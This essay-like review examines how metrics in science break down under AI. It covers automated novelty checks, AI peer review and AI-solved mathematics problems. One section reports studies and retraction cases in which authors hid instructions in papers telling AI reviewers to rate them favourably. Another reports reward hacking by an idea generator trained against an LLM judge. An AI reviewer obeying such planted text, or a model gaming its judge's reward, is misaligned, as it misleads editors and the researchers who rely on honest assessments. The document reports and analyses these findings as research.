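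Experts who expect plagiarism may also see too much of it. In four cases, the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more, and the confirmed figures account for this. A bigger limitation is that Gupta and Pruthi did not have experts examine human-written proposals in the same way, so we can't tell whether 24% is unusually high. The experts considered only two of the 50 documents completely original, but many human proposals would also fail that standard.

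Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could do the experts' job. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o saw a disguised version next to its source, each recognised the copying 89% of the time. When the models had to find the source themselves with an academic search engine, the rates fell to 51% and 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 disguised versions it was given.

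### Automated novelty checks

Most AI scientist systems include an automated check that discards unoriginal ideas. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing checks in October 2026, all but one on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026. They also tested their own check, ClaimNov, which splits a proposal into claims and compares each with the claims of earlier papers.

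The team rewrote each of 95 recent papers as a new proposal in four different disguises, and paired each proposal with a list of up to 20 earlier papers that included the original. A good check should reject the proposal, but pass it once the original is removed from the list. The team also used 400 AI-written ideas that an AI labeller had classed as new and partly matched to papers that researchers published later.

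Annotators then audited 60 AI-written ideas by hand. Of the 45 that came from the 400, they confirmed only 28 as new. The labeller had matched the other 15 to an earlier paper, and the annotators agreed that nine of those were already done. After adjusting for how it had drawn the sample, the team estimated that 60% of the 400 ideas were really new. The last two columns of this table show how six of the checks handled the 45 audited ideas.

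| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Still rejected without the original | New ideas rejected (of 28) | Old ideas rejected (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from the 2024 proposal study | 380 | 359 | 24 | 17 |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 11 | 11 |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 14 | 10 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 0 | 2 |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

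The filter from the 2024 study caught every old idea by rejecting nearly everything. ScholarEval, with the cut-off the team chose, passed everything. On the disguised papers, CoI-Agent and ClaimNov seemed to avoid this trade-off, but they passed almost all of the old ideas in the hand audit. ClaimNov caught 97% of the disguised papers but none of these 17 ideas. A variant of it caught one of the nine other ideas that annotators judged already done. A disguised paper repeats all of the original's contributions, so it is probably easier to spot than an AI-written idea that happens to repeat earlier work. The audit was small, with one annotator per idea, and the team deliberately included some doubtful cases. But it used the kind of ideas that these checks have to judge in practice.

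The results also depend heavily on the model and the papers it is given. According to Gupta and Pruthi, the 2024 filter removed about 1% of proposals when it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an ordinary search. In the test by Liu and colleagues, it ran on Sonnet 4.6 with a list of closely related papers and rejected 96% of the 400 ideas. Because they supplied the papers, their test covers only the recognition of earlier work and not the search for it, where the older tools had mostly failed.

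### Agreement with human judgements

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) compared models' novelty scores with those of human reviewers. Its benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022 and 2023. Seven models read an idea along with summaries of related work and rated its novelty from 1 to 5. The main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each of the five ratings. The newest model, GPT-5 from 2025, did best, scoring 17.2 out of 100.

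On the 277 test ideas, choosing ratings at random would score about 18.5. GPT-5's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points, while answering 3 every time would have been off by 0.86. No model correctly identified any of the 15 ideas in the lowest category, "not novel". Yet the models' written explanations included most of the reviewers' arguments, so a convincing explanation did not indicate an accurate score. Some of the errors may come from the scale, because Schopf and Färber averaged the reviewers' original ratings and sorted them into five new levels. A model that applied the new definitions correctly could still have disagreed with the reviewers.

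Newer models do better on clearer cases. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked six Claude and GPT models, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.4, to distinguish ICLR 2026 papers that reviewers had clearly praised for originality from ones they had clearly criticised for lacking it. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had a macro-F1 of 80.5 with two categories. But when the team asked which of two ideas was more novel, adding to the question that reviewers had found one novel and the other not could change a judge's verdict on more than half of the pairs.

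Other LLM judges preferred AI-written research questions that experts rated lower. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions reconstructed from published papers with the best of five questions by GPT-5.5. In a sample of 50 comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the AI's question less obvious in 82% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52%. Two experts who did not know the source preferred the published paper's question in 78% and 56% of cases.

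Part of the judges' preference for the AI's questions comes from the design. If all six questions were equally good and a judge scored them at random without ties, one of the AI's five would score highest five times out of six, or 83% of the time. The experts preferred the human questions, which the design doesn't explain. They described many of the AI's questions as narrow and too closely tied to the papers it had read. The judges apparently missed how little these questions added. This error is closer to overrating a new but minor idea than to missing a copied one.

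### Newer workflows

The studies by Si and colleagues and by Gupta and Pruthi used proposals from 2024 AI systems. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (January 2026) tested whether newer, multi-step systems do better. Six experts rated proposals from five workflows. The average novelty score was 4.17 out of 5 for both a workflow modelled on Google's Co-Scientist, in which several AI agents debate an idea, and one using Gemini 3 Pro. It was 3.83 for a workflow that used GPT-5.1 to break a problem into smaller questions, and 2.17 for one that only criticised and revised its own drafts.

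Proposals from the three better workflows had middling feasibility scores of 2.83 to 3.00. Novelty and feasibility had a weak positive correlation of 0.23, so more novel proposals were not generally less feasible. This is encouraging, but the study had 30 ratings in total and no human proposals for comparison. Nobody searched for copied sources or carried out the ideas, so the raters may have missed earlier work and the ideas may fail in practice.

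### Optimising ideas for the judge

Many systems already select ideas by an LLM judge's score, which puts some optimisation pressure on that score. Si and colleagues' ranker correctly picked the accepted paper in 71% of pairs of conference submissions, but it agreed with the experts' scores only 53% of the time when they tested it on the proposals in their study. When such a judge is used to choose the top few of 200 ideas, its quirks strongly affect which ideas are chosen.

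Training an idea generator on the score optimises for it more strongly. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with GRPO, the training method behind the story-writing experiments. The researchers tried more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions and found "numerous forms of reward hacking" in the generator's output. They then refined the instructions and had several AI agents deliberate before giving a score. This is the most direct evidence of a generator optimised against its rater, because the reward hacking appeared during training on the judge's score.

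Idea scores are likely to become targets more often. *IdeaReward* (November 2026) trains reward models for research ideas and calls existing LLM judgements of them unreliable. Liu and colleagues suggest that ClaimNov could also serve as a reward, but they have run only a small pilot in which a generator responds to its rejections. Training a generator on ClaimNov's verdicts would do little to steer it away from old ideas like the ones ClaimNov passed in the hand audit.

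## Manipulation tests of peer review

Reviewers' scores help decide which papers a journal or conference publishes, and publication affects who gets jobs and grants, so the scores have long been targets. Until recently, an author who wanted a higher score had to impress a few strangers and got very few attempts. Now many reviewers give papers to language models, and authors can run similar models on their own drafts as often as they like. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), detection software classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR's 2026 conference as entirely AI-written. If those reviews were spread randomly across papers, a paper with four reviews had a 61% chance of getting at least one.

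A manipulation test measures how much authors could raise a paper's review score by changing only its presentation. Researchers change how the paper is presented, leave its experiments and results alone, and have the same reviewer score both versions. Because the science is the same, a reliable rise in the score must come from the presentation.

The results need careful interpretation. Clearer writing may deserve a higher mark for presentation, but not for the soundness of the experiments. AI reviewers also often give the same paper a different score the second time, so a test has to measure how often scores rise when the paper hasn't changed.

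### Reworded abstracts

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing only a paper's abstract, about 3.5% of its text, could raise its scores from AI reviewers. Their main test, published in June, used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI systems. A language model reworded each abstract, and the team optimised the wording to raise an AI reviewer's score. They tried three approaches: keeping the original meaning, writing a new but faithful summary of the paper, and exaggerating its contribution. An attempt succeeded if the average score from eight AI reviews rose by a statistically significant amount.

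The team succeeded with about 38% of the papers, counting the best of the three approaches. The rate was over 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had first recommended rejecting and under 30% for borderline ones. In the successful cases, the average rating rose by 1.31 points on a 10-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

With three attempts per paper and the usual 5% significance threshold, chance would produce at most about 15%, so it doesn't explain the 38%. The team also reports that ratings rose, significantly or not, for more than 60% of papers, but this is much weaker evidence. Even if wording made no difference, the best of three new averages would beat the original up to three-quarters of the time.

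The average gains overstate the overall effect because they exclude the failed rewordings. If those had no effect, the gain across all papers was about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT. Real papers also have several reviewers. If one of a paper's four reviews came from a model that the author had successfully manipulated, its average score would rise by 0.2 to 0.3 points, which would matter mainly for papers near the borderline.

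More worryingly, the marks for soundness and contribution rose more than the mark for presentation, although rewording an abstract doesn't make the research any sounder. The AI reviews of a reworded paper also tended to agree with one another more, so an editor who reran the model as a check could be falsely reassured. Abstracts optimised for one model also raised other models' ratings, though less often, so an author wouldn't need to know which model a reviewer uses. Optimising an abstract took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

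The method worked less well on 20 papers already published in *Nature Communications*. Li and colleagues tried only the new-summary approach on these, and it succeeded on four papers with Gemini as the reviewer and one with GPT. One success in 20 is no better than chance. These papers were about twice as long, so the abstract was a smaller part of the model's input. Both reviewers were small, cheap models that newer ones had overtaken by the end of 2026, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

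### Edits in response to an AI review

An author can also ask a model for a review, have it revise the paper accordingly, and repeat. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) automated ten rounds of this for 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for major conferences on language technology. The same model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed and edited the papers. The team tried three sets of editing instructions and, for comparison, had the model review the unedited papers again.

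| Edits | Overall score fell | Stayed the same | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Superficial changes only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Larger changes neither invited nor forbidden | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Anything, including made-up evidence | 28% | 36% | 36% |

With superficial changes, the score rose for 36% of papers. This is a much weaker result than Li and colleagues' 38%, because they counted only significant rises in an average of eight reviews, which chance would rarely produce. Hatzel and colleagues counted any rise, and 27% of scores rose with no editing. The superficial edits therefore made a rise about nine percentage points more likely and a fall about six points less likely. The effect was statistically significant but small, and larger among papers that the conferences had rejected, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell.

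It makes sense that Hatzel and colleagues found a weaker effect, because Li and colleagues applied more optimisation pressure by keeping a new wording only if it scored better than the last one. Hatzel and colleagues' program made changes that addressed the review, whether or not the score then went up.

Surprisingly, permission to invent evidence didn't help more. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the changes introduced contradictions that hurt the paper in the next review, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing much. The second explanation fits the model's edits, which mostly added detail about methods. If that explanation is right, the test is weak evidence of what a dishonest human author could achieve.

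*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single rewrite by an AI model, without repeated optimisation, raised AI review scores. Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" and point out that it breaks no current conference policy, since authors may openly use AI to improve their writing. Hatzel and colleagues object that the rewriting instructions may have encouraged changes to the science as well as the writing. They removed the parts that could have had this effect and used the rest as their middle set of instructions, which produced no significant gain by their strict standard. The two teams used different papers and models, so their results don't settle whether rewriting the prose alone raises scores. The best test would be to have people review both versions of each paper, which Hatzel and colleagues did not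 do.

### Hidden instructions

Some authors have tried the cruder method of hiding text in a paper that tells an AI reviewer to be favourable. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested this by having ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 54% of the papers without hidden text and 100% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 100%, but it had recommended accepting 94% of the unaltered papers, while human reviewers' ratings were favourable 43% of the time. A reviewer that lenient is of little use even if every author is honest. The models that resisted the hidden text, such as Llama 3.1 70B, also tended to give ratings that didn't exist on the review form, so they may have resisted only because they were bad at following instructions in general.

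Newer models can also be manipulated. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers and found that hidden instructions could raise low-scoring papers to acceptance-level ratings in a substantial fraction of cases. The effect varied greatly between model families, as did the ratings of unaltered papers. Llama 3.3 70B rated papers from one conference 2.4 points higher than people had, while GPT-5.4 rated papers from two others about half a point lower than people had.

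In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) described a hidden instruction in a paper published in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) says the authors confirmed inserting the text. Retraction Watch also reported that Nick Brown, who investigates suspect papers, had found an instruction in a figure in a preprint, although the journal version didn't contain it. These cases show that authors have tried the method, but not that any reviewer gave the papers to an AI system or that the instructions affected a decision.

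Hidden text is easier to police than rewording. Brown found his example with an ordinary text search, and ICLR now classifies hidden instructions as research misconduct. A reworded abstract looks like normal editing, and a rule against it would be hard to write, let alone enforce.

### AI reviews and strong human reviews

Despite these weaknesses, AI models can write very good reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews, using 124 draft papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high, so this was a much harder test than a comparison with rushed, unpaid referees.

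Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the reviews in each pair twice, once in each order, and judged which was better. It chose Claude's review both times in 132 of the 134 pairs, and in the other two its choice depended on the order. Three former journal editors judged ten pairs each and preferred Claude's review in 26 of 30 judgements.

A language model judge might prefer AI-written text, as some LLM judges of research questions seemed to. King and Worthington tested this by having the human reviews rewritten in an AI style. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage, and also kept it when the comparison covered only reviews of similar length. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the result also held when GPT-5.5 could read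 the draft as well as the reviews.

The researchers also checked individual claims in the reviews against the drafts. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports 57 errors among 1,039 assessments of the AI reviews' claims (5%) and 152 among 956 for the human reviews (16%). This is arguably stronger evidence than the preferences, because a claim that contradicts the paper is wrong however well the reviewer writes.

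*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several criticisms. Nearly all of the papers were quantitative, a language model had chosen the aspects on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. The editors also hadn't read the drafts, so they could judge whether a review seemed helpful but not whether it was right. None of this explains the difference in error rates, and Erz thinks language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

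Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* in which people raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In Carnegie Mellon's CMU Paper Reviewer project, scientists judged each point in a review, and GPT-5.2's reviews matched or beat those of the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. AAAI, a large AI conference, officially added an AI review to each of 22,977 papers in its 2026 cycle. Authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones at identifying technical errors.

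### Accuracy and resistance

These findings don't contradict the manipulation tests, which measure resistance, or how little a score changes between two versions of the same paper. The findings here concern accuracy, or how well a reviewer's scores distinguish between papers of different merit.

Suppose that merit correlates with polish at 0.8 among ordinary papers, because careful scientists also tend to write carefully. One reviewer scores only polish, so the scores correlate with merit at 0.8. A second reviewer judges merit directly but makes random errors as large as the real differences between papers, which gives a correlation of 0.71. A validation study would favour the first reviewer. Then every author gets a tool that makes any paper perfectly polished. The first reviewer now gives every paper the same score, which is useless, while the second reviewer is as accurate as before. The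 first reviewer's scores fail because of causal Goodhart, since polish was correlated with merit but did not cause it.

Resistance to manipulation isn't enough either, since a reviewer who decides by coin toss can't be influenced by any abstract. The two properties may even conflict, as with the models in Keuper's test that ignored both the hidden instructions and the review form.

King and Worthington's comparison assessed the quality of AI reviews of ordinary drafts, whose authors wrote for human readers, in some cases before ChatGPT existed. It didn't test acceptance decisions or whether papers improved after the reviews. Using AI to help authors revise is safer than using it to score papers, since an author gains nothing by fooling an AI that only gives advice.

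The distinction matters for one of King and Worthington's suggestions. As Turner describes it, a journal would publish its official AI reviewing instructions, and authors would use them to revise their papers and submit the final AI review with the paper. The editor would see a second AI review based on private instructions. Papers would improve if authors fixed the real problems the AI review found, but the review would become a target that authors could test against without limit. The private instructions would help only partly, because Li and colleagues found that abstracts optimised for one set of reviewing instructions often scored higher under another.

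### A randomised ban on AI at ICML

If AI assistance distorted reviewing, banning it might change which papers are accepted. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised test of this at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One of the conference's two policies banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth to the ban.

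Banning reviewers from using AI barely changed the decisions. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores on a six-point scale were 3.31 and 3.32. With samples of this size, the true difference in acceptance rates is probably under three percentage points. Reviews were about 7% longer when reviewers could use AI, and the area chairs, who supervise reviewers, rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings.

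Part of the reason may be that many reviewers ignored the ban. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use. Respondents often blamed their workload or were unsure what was allowed. The true figures could be higher, since the survey was voluntary and left out reviewers the conference had already caught. A commercial detector classified only 52% of sampled reviews under the ban as written by a person, compared with 37% under the looser policy. Detectors often mistake polished human writing for AI writing, so these percentages are rough, but the gap suggests that the ban reduced AI use.

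ICML used its own hidden instructions to catch reviewers who broke its ban on using language models. It altered the papers under the ban so that a language model would put two rare phrases into any review it wrote, and staff checked each match by hand. This identified 398 reviewers who were required to review because they had submitted papers, and the conference rejected 497 of their submissions. The method flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, and it could catch only people who uploaded the whole file and kept the phrases in the review.

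The experiment is good evidence that this particular ban made little difference to outcomes. It doesn't compare AI reviewing with human reviewing, because both groups contained some of each and the looser policy still reserved judgement for people. It also doesn't show whether manipulation works, because two policies can accept the same share of papers on average even if one of them favours authors who tailor their papers to a language model.

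### Disagreement and collusion among human reviewers

Human review is a weak standard for judging AI review. In the papers that Hatzel and colleagues studied, two human reviewers' overall scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.26. Qwen3.6-35B's scores had a similar correlation with human scores, 0.28, but the team compared each AI score with the closest human one, which makes the model look better than it is. Judged by the average size of its errors, even the best AI reviewer was barely better than giving every paper 2.5 out of 5.

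Decisions are noisy too. Hatzel and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees considered the same papers. The second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted, and accepted roughly 15% of those that the first rejected.

An author can exploit this noise by resubmitting a rejected paper unchanged. If the chance of acceptance stayed at 15% each time, three more submissions would give the paper a 39% chance of getting in somewhere. The real figure is probably lower, since papers that several committees have rejected tend to be worse. Still, human review can also reward persistence instead of merit.

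People can also miss errors and respond to irrelevant features. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that researchers had planted in a paper, while GPT-4 could identify some such flaws. Another experiment, at NeurIPS in 2022, was a manipulation test with human judges, who rated reviews as better after researchers had lengthened them without adding useful information.

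Human reviewers can also cheat together. In a 2021 article in *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientist Michael Littman described *collusion rings*, whose members secretly tell one another which papers they have submitted. Many conferences hide authors' names but let reviewers say which papers they would like to review. Ring members ask for one another's papers, hide their connection and write glowing reviews regardless of the papers' quality. Littman explains how the rings work but doesn't measure how common they are.

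ICML had about 17,300 reviewers in its main track and about 3.8 reviews per paper. If it assigned papers purely at random, a given friend would have about a 1 in 4,600 chance of reviewing a given paper, so rings depend on influencing the assignment. A friend who gives a paper a 6 instead of an honest 3 raises the average of four reviews by 0.75 points. That is about one standard deviation of papers' average scores, enough to lift an average paper into roughly the top sixth, and the conference accepts about a quarter of papers. Li and colleagues' rewording would have a smaller effect if it influenced only a single AI review.

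Manipulation tests can't detect collusion, because a collusion ring works through the reviewer and doesn't alter the paper. AI reviewers have an advantage here, since they have no personal ties to bias their scores. But a ring helps only its members, while any author can use wording that raises a popular model's scores. If many reviewers rely on that model, the same wording could raise several of a paper's scores at once.

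## Famous problems and paper counts in mathematics and computer science

An author who rewords an abstract or buys citations raises a score without doing better work. In mathematics, solving famous problems became a weaker measure of new understanding in 2026, even though the work was real. AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had wanted to prove for decades. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly understood something new, but a correct proof no longer guarantees that anyone understands why the theorem is true.

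### The Fields medallists' declaration

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) explained this change with Goodhart's law. Mathematicians have several goals, including solving problems, building theories and training students, and progress on one used to bring progress on the others. Someone would invent a technique to solve a hard problem, students would learn it, and eventually it would reach the textbooks. Solved problems could therefore serve as a proxy for progress on the other goals. Tao expects AI to break this link because generative models optimise for output that looks right and AI companies profit from achievements that are easy to advertise. The first reason matters less when a computer has checked the proof, but the second still applies.

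Tao published the essay in August. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. Three days later, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) went through their argument, which has five main steps:

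1. AI systems can now solve major open problems, and AI companies use these problems as benchmarks.
2. Famous problems serve as landmarks. Solving one has usually meant finding a new insight, method or concept, which other mathematicians then simplified until students could learn it.
3. Solving problems is therefore "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.
4. Producing answers faster than people can absorb them doesn't serve that goal. Companies have rushed out some solutions without taking the time to extract the new ideas or credit earlier work.
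5. Ideas stay alive only if people develop them and pass them on, and students become researchers partly by working on problems.

The signatories conclude that the companies' race may damage mathematics even when the answers are correct.

History supports the claim that people learn from problems, even ones they fail to solve. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and he understood that topic much better when he later met it in class. The prediction of lasting harm is harder to support because the change was only months old.

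Some evidence supports the worry about speed. Tao describes five stages that a result should pass through: someone proves it, verifies it and explains it clearly, other mathematicians absorb it, and it becomes part of the standard theory. AI is speeding up the early stages most. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but only ten came with a summary of the model's attempts at the problem. Tao thinks that false starts and signs of difficulty help readers learn, and warns that AI can polish a proof until the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

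### A proof without understanding

Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he objects to treating understanding as the one right goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, while for others it is the reverse, and he thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. For those who mainly want to solve problems, a solved problem is the goal itself rather than a proxy for it, so Goodhart's law doesn't apply.

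Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that truth has value whether or not anyone understands it. He points out that mathematicians already build on theorems they do not fully understand, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. András Juhász of Oxford similarly argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, but not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

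A list of true statements is less useful than it sounds. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding can't work out which questions they need answered. An engineer with a perfect theorem-proving machine would still have to know what to ask it.

The most hopeful reply is that understanding can come after the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers could do new things with them, some of practical value. An early sign that the papers contain such ideas comes from Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He found his own favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". This is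 one mathematician's reaction within days of the release, but he knows the technique better than almost anyone.

In a response published alongside Nguyen's, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results. He complains that universities spent decades rewarding lists of publications and can hardly blame machines for producing papers efficiently. An anecdote in Bessis (2026), *The fall of the theorem economy*, supports him. David Bessis had left academia and founded a startup when he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide, without a written proof. He hoped someone else would develop it, but later realised that claiming the result had removed anyone else's incentive to write it up. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, mathematicians rewarded the measured task of being first and neglected the unmeasured task of explaining.

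### How many famous problems have fallen

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted the famous problems that had been solved by early December. The post ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for one year was four. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, added the most famous on 20 November, when he proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

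The number of papers that mention an open problem is a reasonable proxy for its importance. Mathematicians usually mention a problem because a new result depends on it, makes progress on it or would follow from it, so a problem with many mentions probably matters to many people's work. Mention counts share some faults with citation counts. Old problems have had longer to collect mentions, large fields produce more papers, and an important question without a standard name is hard to search for. But until now nobody had a reason to inflate mention counts, because no reward depended on them.

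A ranked list also makes it harder to exaggerate progress by reporting only successes. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems posed to its model, a success rate of about 9%. They also note that the results covered 90 of the top 500 problems on another list, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). ProofAtlas has language models compare problems in pairs, weighing factors such as fame, scientific impact and importance within a field. This method can identify a significant problem that few papers name, but the ranking will reflect whatever the models overrate.

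djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372. The share matters because one counterexample is enough to refute a general conjecture, and a computer can sometimes find it by searching a huge number of cases, without any new idea. Critics could discount these totals if AI had mostly found counterexamples. The two counts probably overlap, so they aren't independent, but they are still good evidence that AI systems did not reach these totals mainly by refuting false conjectures. The counts don't measure how many of the general proofs anyone has learned from.

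### Causal or extremal?

Causal Goodhart fits this case best. People used to solve famous problems by first finding a new way to think about them, and that understanding helped produce the proof. A company can now get a proof from an AI system without first finding a new way to think about the problem.

Extremal Goodhart doesn't fit, because the link between proofs and understanding has broken for modest results as well as the most spectacular ones. Tao describes a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. No expert has volunteered to check many of these, and some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to do it themselves. Submitting such a proof to a conference to improve a CV has an adversarial element, but a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't exploit a weakness in anyone's scoring.

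The causal account needs a qualification because proofs also produce understanding in their readers. An AI proof can still do this, as Sauer's reaction suggests, but people may now have to read the proof after it is finished, and somebody has to want to do so.

Whether the metric has failed depends on what people use it for. A checked proof is as good a sign as ever that a theorem is true, and a solved problem is strong evidence of an AI system's ability, provided the developer also reports the system's failures. But a solved problem has become a poor sign that a paper's author understands the subject, which is what conferences and hiring committees mostly used it for. The metric has failed for them, but that doesn't give them a reason to value understanding less. Mathematicians also now have to decide how much solving problems and understanding them are each worth, a choice they could avoid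 while the two went together.

### New rules for conferences and hiring

Some institutions have begun to ask what they want to reward. In Rabani, Canetti and Servedio's *FOCS community survey*, the organisers of FOCS, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, ask which of its traditional goals, such as selecting the best papers or introducing young researchers to the field, should remain priorities in 2027. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, urges committees to use this year's job listings to name the activities they value, and then to reward them.

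STOC, another leading conference in the field, has gone further. Its *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the changes to AI tools that let authors solve important problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. The organisers also feared a surge in submissions, because STOC had received about 800 in each of the two previous years and two other theory conferences had just seen increases of 50% and 66%. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The STOC list shows 1,665. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, so papers have become cheap to produce, but the doubling in submissions doesn't show how many authors failed to understand their papers.

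STOC's first rule limits each author to five submissions. This makes authors choose, so their submissions should partly reflect which work they think is best. The limit is loose, since someone who used to submit one paper a year can now submit five, and a prolific author can submit extra papers under colleagues' names.

Authors must also put their names on their submissions, which STOC makes public. The rule is meant to measure whether they are willing to stand behind the work. It should deter people who care about their reputation, but not a newcomer who wants one impressive line on a CV. Reviewers who can see the names may also favour famous authors, and a group could exploit that by adding a well-known colleague. Public posting also lets authors claim a result even if their paper is rejected. If Bessis is right about incentives, a hasty paper could discourage someone else from writing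 a better one.

The most direct attempt to measure understanding is a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the paper. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Watching every video once would take roughly 550 to 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members, so the check is practical.

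Authors could also game the rule by rehearsing a script written by a language model, and reviewers cannot interrupt a recording to ask questions. The rule may also penalise people who understand their work but speak poorly on camera. Tao proposes a similar but stricter standard, that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Live questions would make either test harder to pass by memorising. STOC lets reviewers use language models too, which exposes its decisions to the kinds of manipulation researchers have found in AI peer review.

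The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a proposal by a group of theory faculty in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026). Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. The cut-off date suggests that the group still considers older publication lists as informative as they used to be. It also gives an advantage to established researchers, who can show 20 papers from before that date, while a new graduate can show only three.

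Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that German and Dutch funding agencies judge applicants' records on a few selected papers, and that every hiring committee she has served on asked for three. She points out that applicants under such a rule care only about their best three papers, because a fourth doesn't count.

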